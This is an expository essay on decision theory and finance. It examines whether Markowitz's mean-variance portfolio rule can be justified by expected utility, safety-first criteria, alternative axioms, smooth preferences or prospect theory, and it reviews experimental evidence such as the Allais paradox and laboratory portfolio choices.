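Suppose an investor with wealth w puts a share x into a risky asset and the rest into a safe asset that turns each dollar into R_f dollars. The risky asset's return exceeds the safe one by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The usual derivation expands the utility function U around expected final wealth, as the mean-centred formula does. But expected wealth depends on x, so the curvature of U at that point does too. The equation for the best x therefore contains the third derivative of U, although the approximation was meant to stop at the second. Whelan (2026) explains in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance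 Portfolio Choice* that derivations usually avoid this problem by assuming that μ is almost zero.

He expands utility around wR_f instead, the wealth that the investor would have with only the safe asset. This doesn't depend on x. The best share is then

x = (R_f/ρ) × μ/(σ² + μ²),

where ρ is relative risk aversion at that wealth. The denominator is the average squared excess return, as in the earlier formula for an investor with quadratic utility, because any second-order approximation around a fixed point is itself a quadratic utility function.

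With several risky assets, the investor apparently needs a different portfolio from Markowitz's, since the formula uses average products of excess returns instead of covariances. Whelan shows that the proportions are the same. Take the earlier assets A and B, with means of 6 and 10 per cent, standard deviations of 10 and 20 per cent and no correlation, and add a safe rate of 2 per cent. The excess returns average 4 and 8 per cent. With covariances, the holdings are proportional to 0.04/0.01 = 4 and 0.08/0.04 = 2. With average products, they solve

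0.0116a + 0.0032b = 0.04,

0.0032a + 0.0464b = 0.08,

which gives a = 3.03 and b = 1.52. Both methods put two dollars into A for every dollar in B. Only the total differs, by a factor of 1/(1 + S²), where S is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. In this example S² is 0.32. In monthly US data from 1926 to 2026, Whelan finds that it is about 0.03, so the factor is close to one.

He then checks whether the third-order term, which accounts for skewness, changes the portfolio. For US stocks and government bonds, stocks make up 40.2 per cent of the risky money under the second-order formula and 41.0 to 41.6 per cent under the third-order formula, depending on ρ. Across ten industry portfolios, no share changes by much more than four percentage points. The correction mainly raises the total amount invested, by 3 to 14 per cent.

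Adding a fourth-order term, which penalises extreme returns, reverses some of this. In the later paper, the share of stocks falls from 39.95 per cent under the second-order formula to 35.7 per cent under the fourth-order formula for ρ = 1, and to 38.5 per cent for ρ = 5. In the industry data, the total invested falls by up to 9 per cent.

Whelan also compares the second-order portfolio with the one that would have maximised expected utility over the whole century, for power utility functions with different values of ρ. He uses the index of Kroll, Levy and Markowitz, and his naive portfolio divides the same total equally among the risky assets. The table below lists the share of the possible gain that the second-order portfolio misses and the loss in certainty equivalent, which is Samuelson's measure, calculated from Whelan's utility figures.

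| Assets | ρ | Share of gain missed | Monthly loss on 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks and bonds | 1 | 4.9% | 26,000 |
| Stocks and bonds | 2 | 0.6% | 300 |
| Ten industries | 2 | 2.5% | 11,000 |
| Ten industries | 3 | 1.3% | 3,800 |
| Ten industries | 5 | 0.9% | 1,400 |

Most of these losses are far larger than those Cremers, Kritzman and Page found, because Whelan's investors can borrow. The investor in the first row holds stocks and bonds worth eight times their wealth, yet the loss is only about 0.3 per cent a year. But the table omits the case of ten industries with ρ = 1, because the second-order portfolio would have lost more than the investor's entire wealth in some months. Whelan calls this a limitation, since a parabola does not fall towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

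Whelan's result is more specific than that of Kroll, Levy and Markowitz. They showed that a good portfolio exists on the efficient frontier, and he gives a formula for finding one. His formula can be less accurate than the textbook one, μ/(ρσ²). Suppose the safe asset returns nothing and a risky asset gains 25 or loses 15 per cent on a coin toss. For power utility with ρ = 3, the best share to hold in the risky asset is 43 per cent. Whelan's formula gives 39 per cent and the textbook formula gives 42. Whelan's error costs the investor only about 0.01 per cent of their wealth, because near the best portfolio the loss grows with the square of the error.

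Whelan emphasises that his derivation needs only smooth, concave utility and finite moments. The formula's accuracy, however, still depends on the risks being moderate.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

These results support the complaint that Markowitz made most often in his later years. People commonly say that mean-variance analysis assumes normal returns or quadratic utility. Markowitz replied in 2014 that they confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones. Either assumption is enough to make mean-variance analysis agree with expected utility, but the analysis can also be sound when neither holds. He and Blay named this mistake the "Great Confusion". Kritzman reports that they compare people who persist in it to those who still believed in a flat earth 60 years after Columbus.

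The charge against the critics is fair if the standard is good approximation. The tests found little loss from using mean and variance, even though the funds' returns were skewed rather than normal and the investors had logarithmic rather than quadratic utility. But the critics are right that exact agreement on *all* gambles requires quadratic utility.

Markowitz required only that the method come close to maximising expected utility for many risk-averse investors. It does so for diversified funds, but it can fail for an investor who borrows heavily.

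According to another review of *Risk–Return Analysis* (2017), Markowitz also used a century of data to test whether other measures of risk approximate expected logarithmic utility better than variance does. He tried value at risk (a loss that the investor will exceed only with some small probability), expected tail loss and semideviation (the square root of semivariance), and none improved on variance. Markowitz acknowledged that the study was not comprehensive, but he objected to the argument that returns are not normal and "therefore, my risk measure is best".

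Judging risk measures by how well they approximate logarithmic utility favours variance. For any smooth utility function, variance gives the first correction to the utility of the mean in a Taylor expansion, so unsurprisingly it approximates the logarithm well. People who penalise expected tail loss because they care about the worst cases are not trying to approximate a logarithm.

Markowitz's defence is limited because these tests measure error as distance from expected utility, so the mean-variance answer counts as the mistaken one whenever the two rules disagree. For someone who accepts the expected utility maxim, a loss as small as 50 dollars a month is an excellent reason to use the efficient frontier. Someone who rejects the maxim would have to measure the loss by their own standard, or find a reason to care about mean and variance directly.

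## Reasons for the mean-variance rule that do not use expected utility

The oldest reason to choose by mean and variance without appealing to the maxim is fear of ruin.

### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952, the year of Markowitz's article, the economist A. D. Roy argued that investors want above all to avoid disaster. Under his safety-first rule, investors set a disaster level d, a return so low that it would force them to change how they live or do business. They then look for the portfolio whose return is least likely to fall to d or below.

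The exact chance of disaster depends on the whole distribution of returns, which few investors know. Roy therefore used Chebyshev's inequality, which puts an upper limit on that chance from the mean and variance alone. Returns of d or less are at least μ − d away from the mean, so if their total probability is P, they contribute at least P(μ − d)² to the variance. Hence

P ≤ σ²/(μ − d)²,

and Roy's investor makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

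The earlier assets A and B have means of 6 and 10 per cent, standard deviations of 10 and 20 per cent and no correlation. If disaster is a loss of 10 per cent or more, the bound is lowest when the holdings are proportional to (μ − d)/σ², which is 16/100 = 0.16 for A and 20/400 = 0.05 for B. The investor therefore puts about 76 per cent in A and 24 per cent in B.

| Share in B | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (%) | Roy's bound | Chance of disaster if returns are normal |
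|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 39% | 5.5% |
| 24% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 28% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 7.6 | 10.0 | 32% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 15.9% |

As long as the mean is above d, a higher mean or a lower variance reduces the bound, so Roy's portfolio is always efficient. The investor has to choose the disaster level d instead of a constant k for the variance penalty, and most people would find d easier to choose. De Finetti had used the same ratio for his insurance company, but he assumed normal returns. Baumol's later criterion reverses Roy's by fixing the number of standard deviations and calculating the floor.

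The bound is very loose. If returns are normal, the true chance of disaster is 3 per cent, not 28. If disaster means any return of zero or less, the best portfolio has 29 per cent in B and a bound of 164 per cent, which gives no information about its safety. A sharper inequality, σ²/(σ² + (μ − d)²), leads to the same portfolios and never exceeds 100 per cent. For the portfolio with 24 per cent in B, it gives 22 per cent. No valid bound that uses only mean and variance can be lower, because a return that has a 22 per cent chance of being −10 per cent, and is otherwise about 11.7 per cent, has this mean and variance.

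An investor could thus have reason to look only at mean and variance if they trust their estimates of the means and covariances but know nothing about the shape of the distribution. Roy's portfolio gives such an investor the best available guarantee. Few investors are in this position, though, because the past returns from which they estimate covariances also show how often large losses happen.

Using the bound when the investor knows the shape of the distribution can lead to odd choices. Suppose the choice is between a sure return of zero and a coin toss between 0 and 20 per cent, with d still at −10 per cent. The sure return has a bound of zero. The toss has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so its bound is 25 per cent, although it can't lose anything. An investor who minimises the bound therefore takes the sure zero, which is the same problem Borch raised.

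An investor who knows the distribution should minimise the chance of disaster rather than a bound on it. But that rule is a case of the expected utility maxim. If every return above d has a utility of 1 and every other return has a utility of 0, a portfolio's expected utility is its probability of avoiding disaster. Levy and Sarnat (1972) make this point in *Safety First: An Expected Utility Principle*. Roy's rule is therefore independent of the maxim only while the investor uses the bound in place of the probability.

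### A limit on the chance of ruin

The two-valued utility function is also crude, because it makes a loss of 11 per cent as bad as losing everything and assigns no extra utility to gains. A more common approach is to maximise expected wealth while keeping the chance of ruin below a fixed limit, say 5 per cent.

This rule does conflict with expected utility. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, points out that it violates both continuity and independence, because no gain in expected wealth can make up for exceeding the limit on the chance of ruin. Suppose an investor rejects a gamble with a very high mean in favour of a modest sum for certain, because the gamble's 8 per cent chance of ruin is above the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the investor gets their choice or some other safe amount. Choosing the gamble now brings only a 4 per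 cent chance of ruin, which is within the limit, so the investor chooses it.

Arzac thinks an investor who accepts the axioms should treat the limit as negotiable. He uses a result of Markowitz's, that anyone who obeys the axioms and looks only at expected wealth and the chance of ruin must rank portfolios by

expected wealth − c × (chance of ruin),

where c is a fixed sum. The utility of an amount is then the amount itself, minus c if it falls below the survival level. A person who is already below that level will take fair bets to get above it. Markowitz counted this as a limitation of the function, but Arzac replies that risk may be better than no change for people below subsistence, and he cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil wildcatters.

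The fixed limit can also select portfolios that the formula would not select for any value of c. In one of Arzac's examples, three portfolios have expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12 and chances of ruin of 35, 55 and 75 per cent. A limit of 60 per cent selects the middle one. Under the formula, the middle portfolio beats the first only if c is below 0.4, and it beats the last only if c is above 0.75. Tossing a coin between the first and the last would give the same 55 per cent chance of ruin as the middle portfolio, with a higher expected wealth of about 1.0.

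With normal returns, the fixed limit selects a portfolio on the efficient frontier even though it violates the axioms. Five per cent of normal results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. An investor in A and B who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent or more therefore wants the highest mean for which μ − 1.645σ is at least −10. That portfolio has about 48 per cent in B, and the variance penalty with k of about 0.014 selects the same portfolio. Vandenbroucke and Das credit Das and colleagues with proving in 2010 that this kind of problem is mathematically equivalent to Markowitz's.

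Arzac concludes that under normality, a limit on the chance of ruin offers no real alternative to mean-variance analysis. Someone who rejects the expected utility maxim can therefore justify using the frontier without a utility function. But this justification depends heavily on the normal distribution. If an investor relies instead on the sharper version of Roy's bound, no mix of A and B guarantees a chance of disaster below 22 per cent.

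### Axioms for mean and variance

A more ambitious defence would derive the mean-variance rule from its own axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. Part of Quiggin's complaint was that the rule had no such axioms, but several economists have supplied them.

Nakamura's axioms are the most explicit. They are necessary and sufficient for the mean-variance rule, so a person who rejects any of them must also reject the rule. He keeps completeness and transitivity, and requires independence only among gambles with the same mean. Other axioms say that every gamble has a certainty equivalent and that a higher mean is better when the risk around it stays the same. The remaining axioms are the mirror-image axiom, under which buying and selling a fair lottery ticket are equally good, and an axiom about exchanges.

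The exchange axiom applies when a person faces a fair coin toss, say to win or lose 20, and must attach one prize to winning and another to losing. It requires attaching the prize with the higher mean to losing. This is hard to object to when the prizes are 0 and 10, because the person ends up with −10 or 20 instead of −20 or 30.

If the two prizes have equal means, however, the axiom requires indifference. Suppose one prize is nothing and the other is a second fair toss to win or lose 10. If the second toss follows the loss, the possible results are −30, −10 and 20. If it follows the win, they are −20, 10 and 30. The variance is 450 either way. Most people would probably prefer to take the extra risk after a win. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 100 values their position at 97.8 if the second toss follows the win and at 97.6 if it follows the loss. Economists call this preference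 downside risk aversion, and Nakamura's axiom excludes it. He notes that, within expected utility theory, a nearly identical axiom implies that utility is quadratic.

Restricting independence to gambles with equal means, as the partial independence axiom does, is also hard to justify. The coin-toss argument for independence doesn't depend on means, so anyone it convinces should accept independence for all gambles. Anyone it doesn't convince needs another reason to accept independence when the means are equal. One could say that a coin toss adds a risk of its own only when the means differ, but this already assumes that risk depends on distance from the mean.

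A further axiom gives the score μ − kσ², which penalizes variance. It requires that a person's view of a gamble never depend on unrelated risks, so if adding an independent gamble X to one holding leaves the person exactly as well off, adding X to any other holding must do the same. This axiom comes from Epstein (1985), *Decreasing Risk Aversion and Mean-Variance Analysis*.

The earlier coin toss, which wins 75 or loses 25, has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 50, so it scores 0 under both μ − 0.01σ² and μ − 0.5σ. If the person already bears an independent risk with a standard deviation of 120, adding the toss raises the total standard deviation only to 130, because the variances of independent risks add. The toss is then worth 25 − 5 = 20 under μ − 0.5σ, but still 0 under μ − 0.01σ².

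A rule that ignores unrelated holdings lets a person judge one risk without listing all the others, but it also ignores the person's wealth. Under such a rule, someone who sold Bernoulli's lottery ticket for 9,000 ducats when poor would have to accept the same price after becoming rich.

In his main result, Epstein formulates postulates of decreasing risk aversion, under which people mind risk less as they get richer, and proves that only mean-variance preferences can satisfy them. This is surprising because critics of quadratic utility complain that it makes people *more* averse to risk as they get richer. A mean-variance rule that is not tied to expected utility need not have this defect. Under the score μ − σ²/μ, for example, a variance of 100 lowers the score by 2 at a mean of 50 but by only 0.5 at a mean of 200.

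However, Epstein's postulates must require more than the familiar idea that richer people can bear more risk. People with logarithmic utility fit that idea but don't choose by mean and variance, so they violate the postulates. As Nakamura explains for the case of constant risk aversion, Epstein's condition covers random changes in wealth as well as sure ones. The familiar idea is about sure changes, and it gives much less support to the extension to random ones.

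All of these systems must also leave out the preference for more money in every state. Nakamura reports that when the decision theorist Peter Fishburn added a dominance condition to the assumption that gambles with equal mean and variance are equally good, only the ranking from Borch's paradox remained, which ranks gambles by mean and uses variance only to break ties.

### Disliking every uncorrelated risk

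Löffler (1996), in *Variance Aversion Implies μ-σ²-Criterion*, starts from strict variance aversion, which sounds much weaker than the mean-variance rule. Strictly variance-averse investors dislike any added risk that has a mean of zero and no correlation with what they already hold. If they also prefer more of the safe asset to less, can combine portfolios freely, and have access to a market with a safe asset and at least two distinct kinds of risk, then they choose by mean and variance.

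We can draw portfolios with the same mean as arrows whose length is the standard deviation, with uncorrelated risks at right angles to each other. Adding a small uncorrelated risk to a portfolio turns its arrow slightly and makes it slightly longer. Turning an arrow of length 10 through a right angle in ten equal steps lengthens it to 11.3, while ninety equal steps lengthen it only to 10.14. The investor dislikes every step, so by transitivity they prefer the original portfolio to an uncorrelated one with a standard deviation of 10.14. With enough steps, the difference in standard deviation becomes as small as we like. If preferences are continuous, only the standard deviation can matter among portfolios with the same mean.

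The weak point is the word "uncorrelated". Risk-averse people dislike adding an *independent* fair gamble, but two risks can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose a holding changes by −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and an added risk pays 1, −2 and 1 in those cases. The added risk has a mean of zero and no correlation with the holding. Adding it raises the variance from 66.7 to 68.7 but improves the worst result from −10 to −9. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 20 would welcome it, as would anyone who cared mainly about the worst case. A strictly variance-averse person must reject it, so accepting strict variance aversion already means assuming that covariance captures everything important about how risks combine.

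In *Generalised mean-risk preferences*, Schoch extends Löffler's result to a broad class of other deviation measures. Geometrically, each measure corresponds to a convex body, and the standard deviation corresponds to a ball. If an investor is averse to some other kind of deviation, the same sort of theorem leads to a rule based on that measure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer variance to other deviation measures. Schoch regards the variety as an advantage, because investors who all followed the same mean-variance theory would hold the same risky portfolio, and real investors clearly don't.

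### Probabilities and other measures of dispersion

Markowitz's 1959 argument relied on Savage's axioms for both utility and the investor's personal probabilities. Anyone who rejects those axioms might therefore also lose the basis for the probabilities, which are needed to calculate means and variances.

Qu (2017), in *Subjective mean–variance preferences without expected utility*, fills this gap. His axioms describe a person who assigns their own probabilities to events and judges each portfolio by its mean and variance alone, but who need not maximise expected utility. This is close to what Markowitz needs on page 209 of his book. According to Nakamura, Qu also assumes that the person respects first-order stochastic dominance, which can conflict with mean-variance choice. The two are compatible only if the possible payoffs stay within limits. Under the score μ − 0.02σ², for example, they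 never conflict if no two payoffs differ by more than 25.

Chambers, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *A Two-Parameter Model of Dispersion Aversion*, drop variance but still trade a mean against a measure of spread. They repeat the complaint about missing axioms made by John Quiggin, one of the paper's four coauthors.

In their model, a person first turns outcomes into utilities, then weighs the average utility against its dispersion across states of the world. An earlier theory had already restricted the independence axiom to mixtures with a sure outcome, and they weaken it further so that people can mind dispersion less when they are better off. The restriction to sure outcomes is plausible because a sure outcome can't offset the uncertainty of another prospect. Mixing two uncertain prospects may reduce the overall uncertainty, as when one pays well just when the other pays badly, so it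 can reasonably change a preference.

The measure of dispersion must double when all deviations double, treat gains and losses symmetrically, and never be higher for the sum of two prospects than the sum of their separate dispersions. The standard deviation, the average absolute distance from the mean, and Gini's mean difference (the average gap between two independent draws) all meet these conditions. Much of Markowitz's method works with any of them. The investor still chooses the point where an indifference curve touches the boundary of a convex set, and if utility is linear, investors combine a safe asset with a single risky fund.

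Chambers and colleagues also require that a higher payoff never makes a prospect worse, which severely limits how much weight the standard deviation can get. If a person scores prospects by μ − θσ and there are ten equally likely states, θ can't exceed 1/3. With a hundred such states, it can't exceed about 0.1. When there are many equally likely states, a person who respects dominance can therefore penalize the standard deviation only slightly.

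### Smooth preferences

If no axiom for variance is compelling by itself, perhaps a defender of the mean-variance rule can do without one. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the basic tools of expected utility theory require only smooth preferences, not the independence axiom. Preferences are smooth if the value of a gamble changes gradually, without kinks, as its probabilities change.

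Smooth preferences look approximately like expected utility for small changes to a given gamble, just as a smooth curve looks approximately straight from close up. A person who holds gamble F evaluates such changes as if maximising the average of a utility function, which Machina called the local utility function at F. This function is the same at every gamble for an expected utility maximiser, but for other people it depends on the gamble they start from.

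We can calculate it for the variance penalty by writing the score as E[x] − kE[x²] + kμ². Suppose the person gives up a small fraction ε of gamble F in return for the same chance of receiving the amount x. The mean changes by ε(x − μ), the average squared payoff by ε(x² − E[x²]), and μ² by about 2με(x − μ). Apart from terms that don't depend on x, the score therefore changes by ε times

u(x) = x − k(x − μ)².

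This local utility function is a parabola that peaks 1/(2k) above the mean of the gamble.

With k = 0.02, a sure 12 and an even chance of 0 or 40 both score 12. Suppose a person who has the sure 12 is offered a 1 per cent chance of swapping it for the gamble. The local utility function at the sure 12 gives 12 for keeping it and an average of 10.72 for the gamble, so the offer should lower the score by about 1 per cent of the difference, or 0.0128. The exact fall is 0.0127. The person would therefore refuse a 1 per cent chance of the swap but be indifferent to a certain swap, which violates independence.

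Machina's approach also explains which parts of expected utility theory a variance penalty keeps. A person with smooth preferences dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the mean unchanged if all their local utility functions are concave, and respects first-order stochastic dominance if all of them are increasing. The local functions of the variance penalty are all concave, but each one falls beyond its peak. The penalty therefore still implies risk aversion without the independence axiom, but it can also still violate dominance, which is Borch's problem.

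Markowitz's approximation argument can be restated without the expected utility maxim if preferences are smooth enough. A parabola then fits the local utility function well over a small range, and mean and variance are nearly sufficient for small risks whether or not the person obeys the independence axiom. Smoothness is not an argument for variance in particular, since many other rules are smooth too. *Robust Mean-Variance Approximations* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) derives such approximations for a large class of preferences that respect the desire for more money. They include a second index of variability besides the usual variance term. Researchers who leave it out when they estimate attitudes to risk may get puzzlingly high figures for the dislike of variance.

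The restated argument doesn't cover every alternative to expected utility. In Yaari's theory, a person might give the worse side of a fair coin toss a weight of 60 per cent. A toss to win or lose 10 dollars is then as bad as a sure loss of 2 dollars, and a toss to win or lose one cent is as bad as a sure loss of a fifth of a cent. The equivalent loss is proportional to the standard deviation however small the stakes, so variance is the wrong measure even for tiny risks.

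### Prospect theory and the frontier

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, investors consider gains and losses instead of total wealth, and they weigh losses about 2.25 times as much as gains. They seek risk when facing losses, avoid it when facing gains, and replace probabilities with decision weights. Their choices violate both the expected utility maxim and Markowitz's assumption that investors dislike variance. Levy and Levy (2004), in *Prospect theory and mean-variance analysis*, nevertheless find that when these investors can diversify, the set of portfolios that suits them is almost the same as the mean-variance efficient set, so they can use Markowitz's algorithm.

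Vandenbroucke and Das note that this result assumes normal returns, and it depends mostly on that assumption. In the two-asset example, the portfolio with 40 per cent in B has the same standard deviation as A alone and a mean 1.6 percentage points higher. If returns are normal, it therefore first-order stochastically dominates A, and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, regardless of how they feel about losses.

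Levy, De Giorgi and Hens (2003), in *Two Paradigms and Nobel Prizes in Economics*, show that this reasoning fails for the original version of prospect theory, because that version applies decision weights to each probability separately. If a person gives an even chance a weight of ¾ and value is proportional to money, a coin toss for 50 or 100 dollars is worth ¾ × 50 + ¾ × 100 = 112.50, so the person prefers it to a sure 100 dollars. Such an investor might choose a portfolio below the frontier. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, applies the weights to the probability of doing at least as well or as badly as a given result. This version respects dominance, so with normally distributed returns, investors who follow it prefer a higher mean at any given variance.

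With a safe asset and unlimited borrowing, that preference is enough for all of them to hold the same mix of risky assets. Levy and colleagues use this to defend a central result of the Sharpe-Lintner model, that an asset's expected return above the safe rate is proportional to its covariance with the market. The result holds even if each investor distorts the probabilities differently.

Prospect theory can agree with the mean-variance rule about the mix of risky assets but disagree about how much of them to hold. In the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, the value of a gain or loss is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.88. If investors measure gains and losses relative to what the safe asset would have paid, doubling the risky holding multiplies the value of every result by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. Doubling therefore makes a holding with a positive value better and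 one with a negative value worse, so the investor wants either no risky assets or as many as lenders will finance. The variance penalty, by contrast, always leads to a definite amount.

When returns are not normally distributed, the two approaches can also lead to different mixes. *Cumulative prospect theory and mean–variance analysis* compares the portfolio on the efficient frontier that is best under cumulative prospect theory with the portfolio that is best under that theory overall. The difference was negligible for samples drawn from a normal distribution, even with limits on short sales, but considerable for standard data on the assets that pension funds hold. When call options were available, staying on the frontier led to sizable losses, because investors with these preferences like positively skewed returns and the frontier does not account for skewness.

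The earlier lottery ticket, with its 1 per cent chance of gaining 99 for a price of 1, shows how strong that taste can be. Every mean-variance rule ranks buying and selling it equally. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimated values and weights, the 1 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 5.5 per cent, and buying the ticket has a value of about +1.0, compared with about −4.2 for selling it.

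## How people choose between gambles

In 1952 Markowitz offered his rule as a description of investors as well as advice to them. People often violate the independence axiom, which is a well-known weakness of the expected utility maxim as a description. Mean-variance rules violate the axiom too, so they might describe people better. The best-known test of the axiom is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

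### The Allais paradox

Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* gives the usual version. People first choose between a sure million dollars and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, with nothing otherwise. People most often choose the sure million in the first case and the 10 per cent chance of 5 million in the second.

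No utility function allows both answers. With amounts in millions, the first requires

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and the second requires the opposite.

This violates independence, which is easier to see if each gamble is a draw of one of 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks, a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. On the other 11 tickets, one option pays a million each, while the other pays 5 million on ten tickets and nothing on one. Under the axiom, the 89 tickets should make no difference. But people tend to be more cautious about the 11 tickets when the 89 pay a million, because they will very probably get a million and don't want to be the unlucky one who ends up with nothing. When the 89 pay nothing, they will probably get nothing anyway, so they have less to lose.

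Kahneman and Tversky found a similar pattern in smaller gambles. Machina reports that 80 per cent of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When both chances of winning were a quarter as large, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Laboratory rats choosing between gambles for their daily food have shown the same pattern.

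### What mean and variance predict

The table gives the means and variances of Allais's four options, with amounts in millions.

| Option | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 5, 89% chance of 1 | 1.39 | 1.458 | 1.207 |
| 10% chance of 5 | 0.50 | 2.250 | 1.500 |
| 11% chance of 1 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.313 |

The variance penalty μ − cσ² ranks the sure million above the gamble only if c is greater than 0.39/1.458, or about 0.268. It ranks the 10 per cent chance of 5 million above the 11 per cent chance of 1 million only if c is less than 0.39/2.152, or about 0.181, so no value of c gives both rankings. Including existing savings doesn't change this, because they add the same amount to every score.

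If c lies between these two values, the score violates independence, but in the opposite direction from real people. With c = 0.2, it ranks the gamble above the sure million, but the 11 per cent chance of 1 million above the 10 per cent chance of 5 million. This happens because the penalty grows with distance from the mean, and the prize of 5 million is 3.61 million above the gamble's mean in the first choice and 4.5 million above it in the second. A person who followed the score would therefore become more cautious when the other 89 tickets pay nothing, while real people become bolder.

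The score μ − kσ, which penalises the standard deviation, can produce the common answers, but only if k is between about 0.323 and 0.329. Even then the preferences are weak. With k = 0.325, the gamble is worth about 997,600 dollars, so a person would choose it over the sure payment if that payment fell to 997,000 dollars.

With Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, the variance penalty again can't produce the common answers, but μ − kσ can if k is between 0.125 and 0.166. Because k has no units, we can compare this range with the one from the earlier experiment. The two don't overlap, so nobody with a fixed k would give the common answers in both experiments.

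More flexible mean-variance rules, such as the score μ − 0.3μσ² with amounts in millions, can fit the Allais choices. But in this score the penalty for variance grows with the mean, whereas economists usually assume that people mind risk less as they get richer.

Choices between losses are even harder to explain with a mean-variance rule. When Kahneman and Tversky changed the gains to losses, people tended to prefer an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The gamble has a lower mean and a higher variance, so it is worse under every mean-variance rule. An expected utility maximiser whose utility function is convex over losses could choose it.

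Other findings conflict with both rules. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a lower chance of a larger prize, and later to name a selling price for each. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Anyone who gives each gamble a single value, whether by averaging utilities or by weighing mean against variance, should ask the higher price for the bet they prefer.

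### A direct contest

The Allais paradox uses extreme prizes, and both expected utility and mean-variance might do better with ordinary gambles. Morone's *Comparison of Mean-Variance Theory and Expected-Utility Theory through a Laboratory Experiment* (2007) compares the two directly, which he says nobody had done before. It uses data from a University of York experiment in which 53 people each answered the same 100 questions on five occasions. Each question offered a choice between two gambles, with possible outcomes of losing 25 pounds or winning 25, 75 or 125 pounds. The experimenters played out preferred gambles for real money, and a participation fee of 25 pounds covered any loss.

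Morone fitted a variance-penalty model and an expected utility model to each person's answers, allowing for occasional mistakes. Because the expected utility model has more parameters, he compared the two with a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. On that criterion, expected utility fitted better for 47 to 52 of the 53 people, depending on the session.

For more than half of the people, the two rules differed in fit by less than 5 per cent. But for roughly one person in ten to one in five, the variance penalty made over 2.5 times as many wrong predictions as expected utility. Morone tested only this one mean-variance rule, so a score such as μ − kσ might have done better. Still, expected utility described ordinary choices better than the variance penalty did, even though Allais had discredited it.

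### Gambles with the same mean and variance

Offering people gambles with the same mean and variance tests every mean-variance rule at once. Every such rule implies indifference between these gambles, so people who follow one should show no systematic preference.

Ebert and Wiesen (2009), in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, asked 72 students in Bonn to choose between gambles with the same mean and variance but different skewness. In one pair, the first gamble had a 25 per cent chance of losing 80 experimental units and otherwise lost nothing. The second had a 75 per cent chance of losing 40 and otherwise won 40. Both have a mean of −20 and a variance of 1,200, but the first has a small chance of a large loss, while the second is positively skewed, with a small chance of a gain. Over eight such pairs, the students chose the positively skewed gamble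 77 per cent of the time. Expected utility can account for this preference. Someone with logarithmic utility who starts with 160 units would value their position at 136.3 with the second gamble and 134.5 with the first.

They also tested *prudence*, another name for downside risk aversion, which Nakamura's axioms for the mean-variance rule exclude. A coin toss decides whether the student loses 40 or nothing. One result also brings a fair bet, such as a 90 per cent chance of winning 13.33 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 120, and the student chooses in advance which result that will be. Either choice gives a mean of −20 and a variance of 1,200. In 65 per cent of the choices, students prudently attached the bet to the better result. By the study's criteria, 47 per cent of the students were prudent and 8 per cent imprudent. Nakamura's axioms therefore do not describe these students well.

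Markowitz suggested in 1952 that the third moment, which reflects skewness, might explain gambling. Adding it to the score would help explain the students' choices, because the more popular option in both tests has the higher skewness. But a person who cared only about mean, variance and skewness would favour that option in both tests, and the students' answers to the two were only loosely correlated (0.28). The published version of the study, *Testing for Prudence and Skewness Seeking* (2011), concludes that prudence is more than a taste for skewness.

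These preferences also seem to matter outside the laboratory. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, studied 658 children and adolescents at four German schools. Each student chose between sure sums and coin tosses, beginning with 70 units for certain or an even chance of 0 or 140. The researchers varied the sure sum to find the student's certainty equivalent for each toss, and estimated a utility curve from six of these values. Prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of this curve. Quadratic utility, the only kind that always agrees with a mean-variance rule, has a third derivative of zero.

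In one study, students were on average risk averse and prudent. Prudence was strongly related to health behaviour such as excessive smartphone use, smoking and drinking, whereas risk aversion was not. A mean-variance rule describes an investor's attitude to risk only by how much they dislike variance, and the comparable measure in this study, risk aversion, left out much of the connection between risk and behaviour. The behaviour was self-reported, and the method estimates utility curves instead of testing whether people maximise expected utility.

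### Portfolios in the laboratory

Markowitz wrote about portfolios, so his hypothesis might hold better for investment than for lotteries. In *Experimental tests of the mean-variance model for portfolio selection* (1988), Yoram Kroll, Haim Levy and Amnon Rapoport gave students who knew some statistics 40 portfolio problems and paid them according to their results. Each problem offered two independent risky assets with normally distributed returns. The students could look up past returns and borrow or lend at a fixed rate, but they had to choose only one of the risky assets each time.

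Under these conditions, the best asset does not depend on how much risk the investor wants. Suppose the safe rate is 3 per cent, one asset has a mean return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. Putting half the money in the second asset and half at the safe rate gives a mean of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 10, which beats the first asset. Cautious investors should lend more and bold ones should borrow, but all should choose the second asset over the first.

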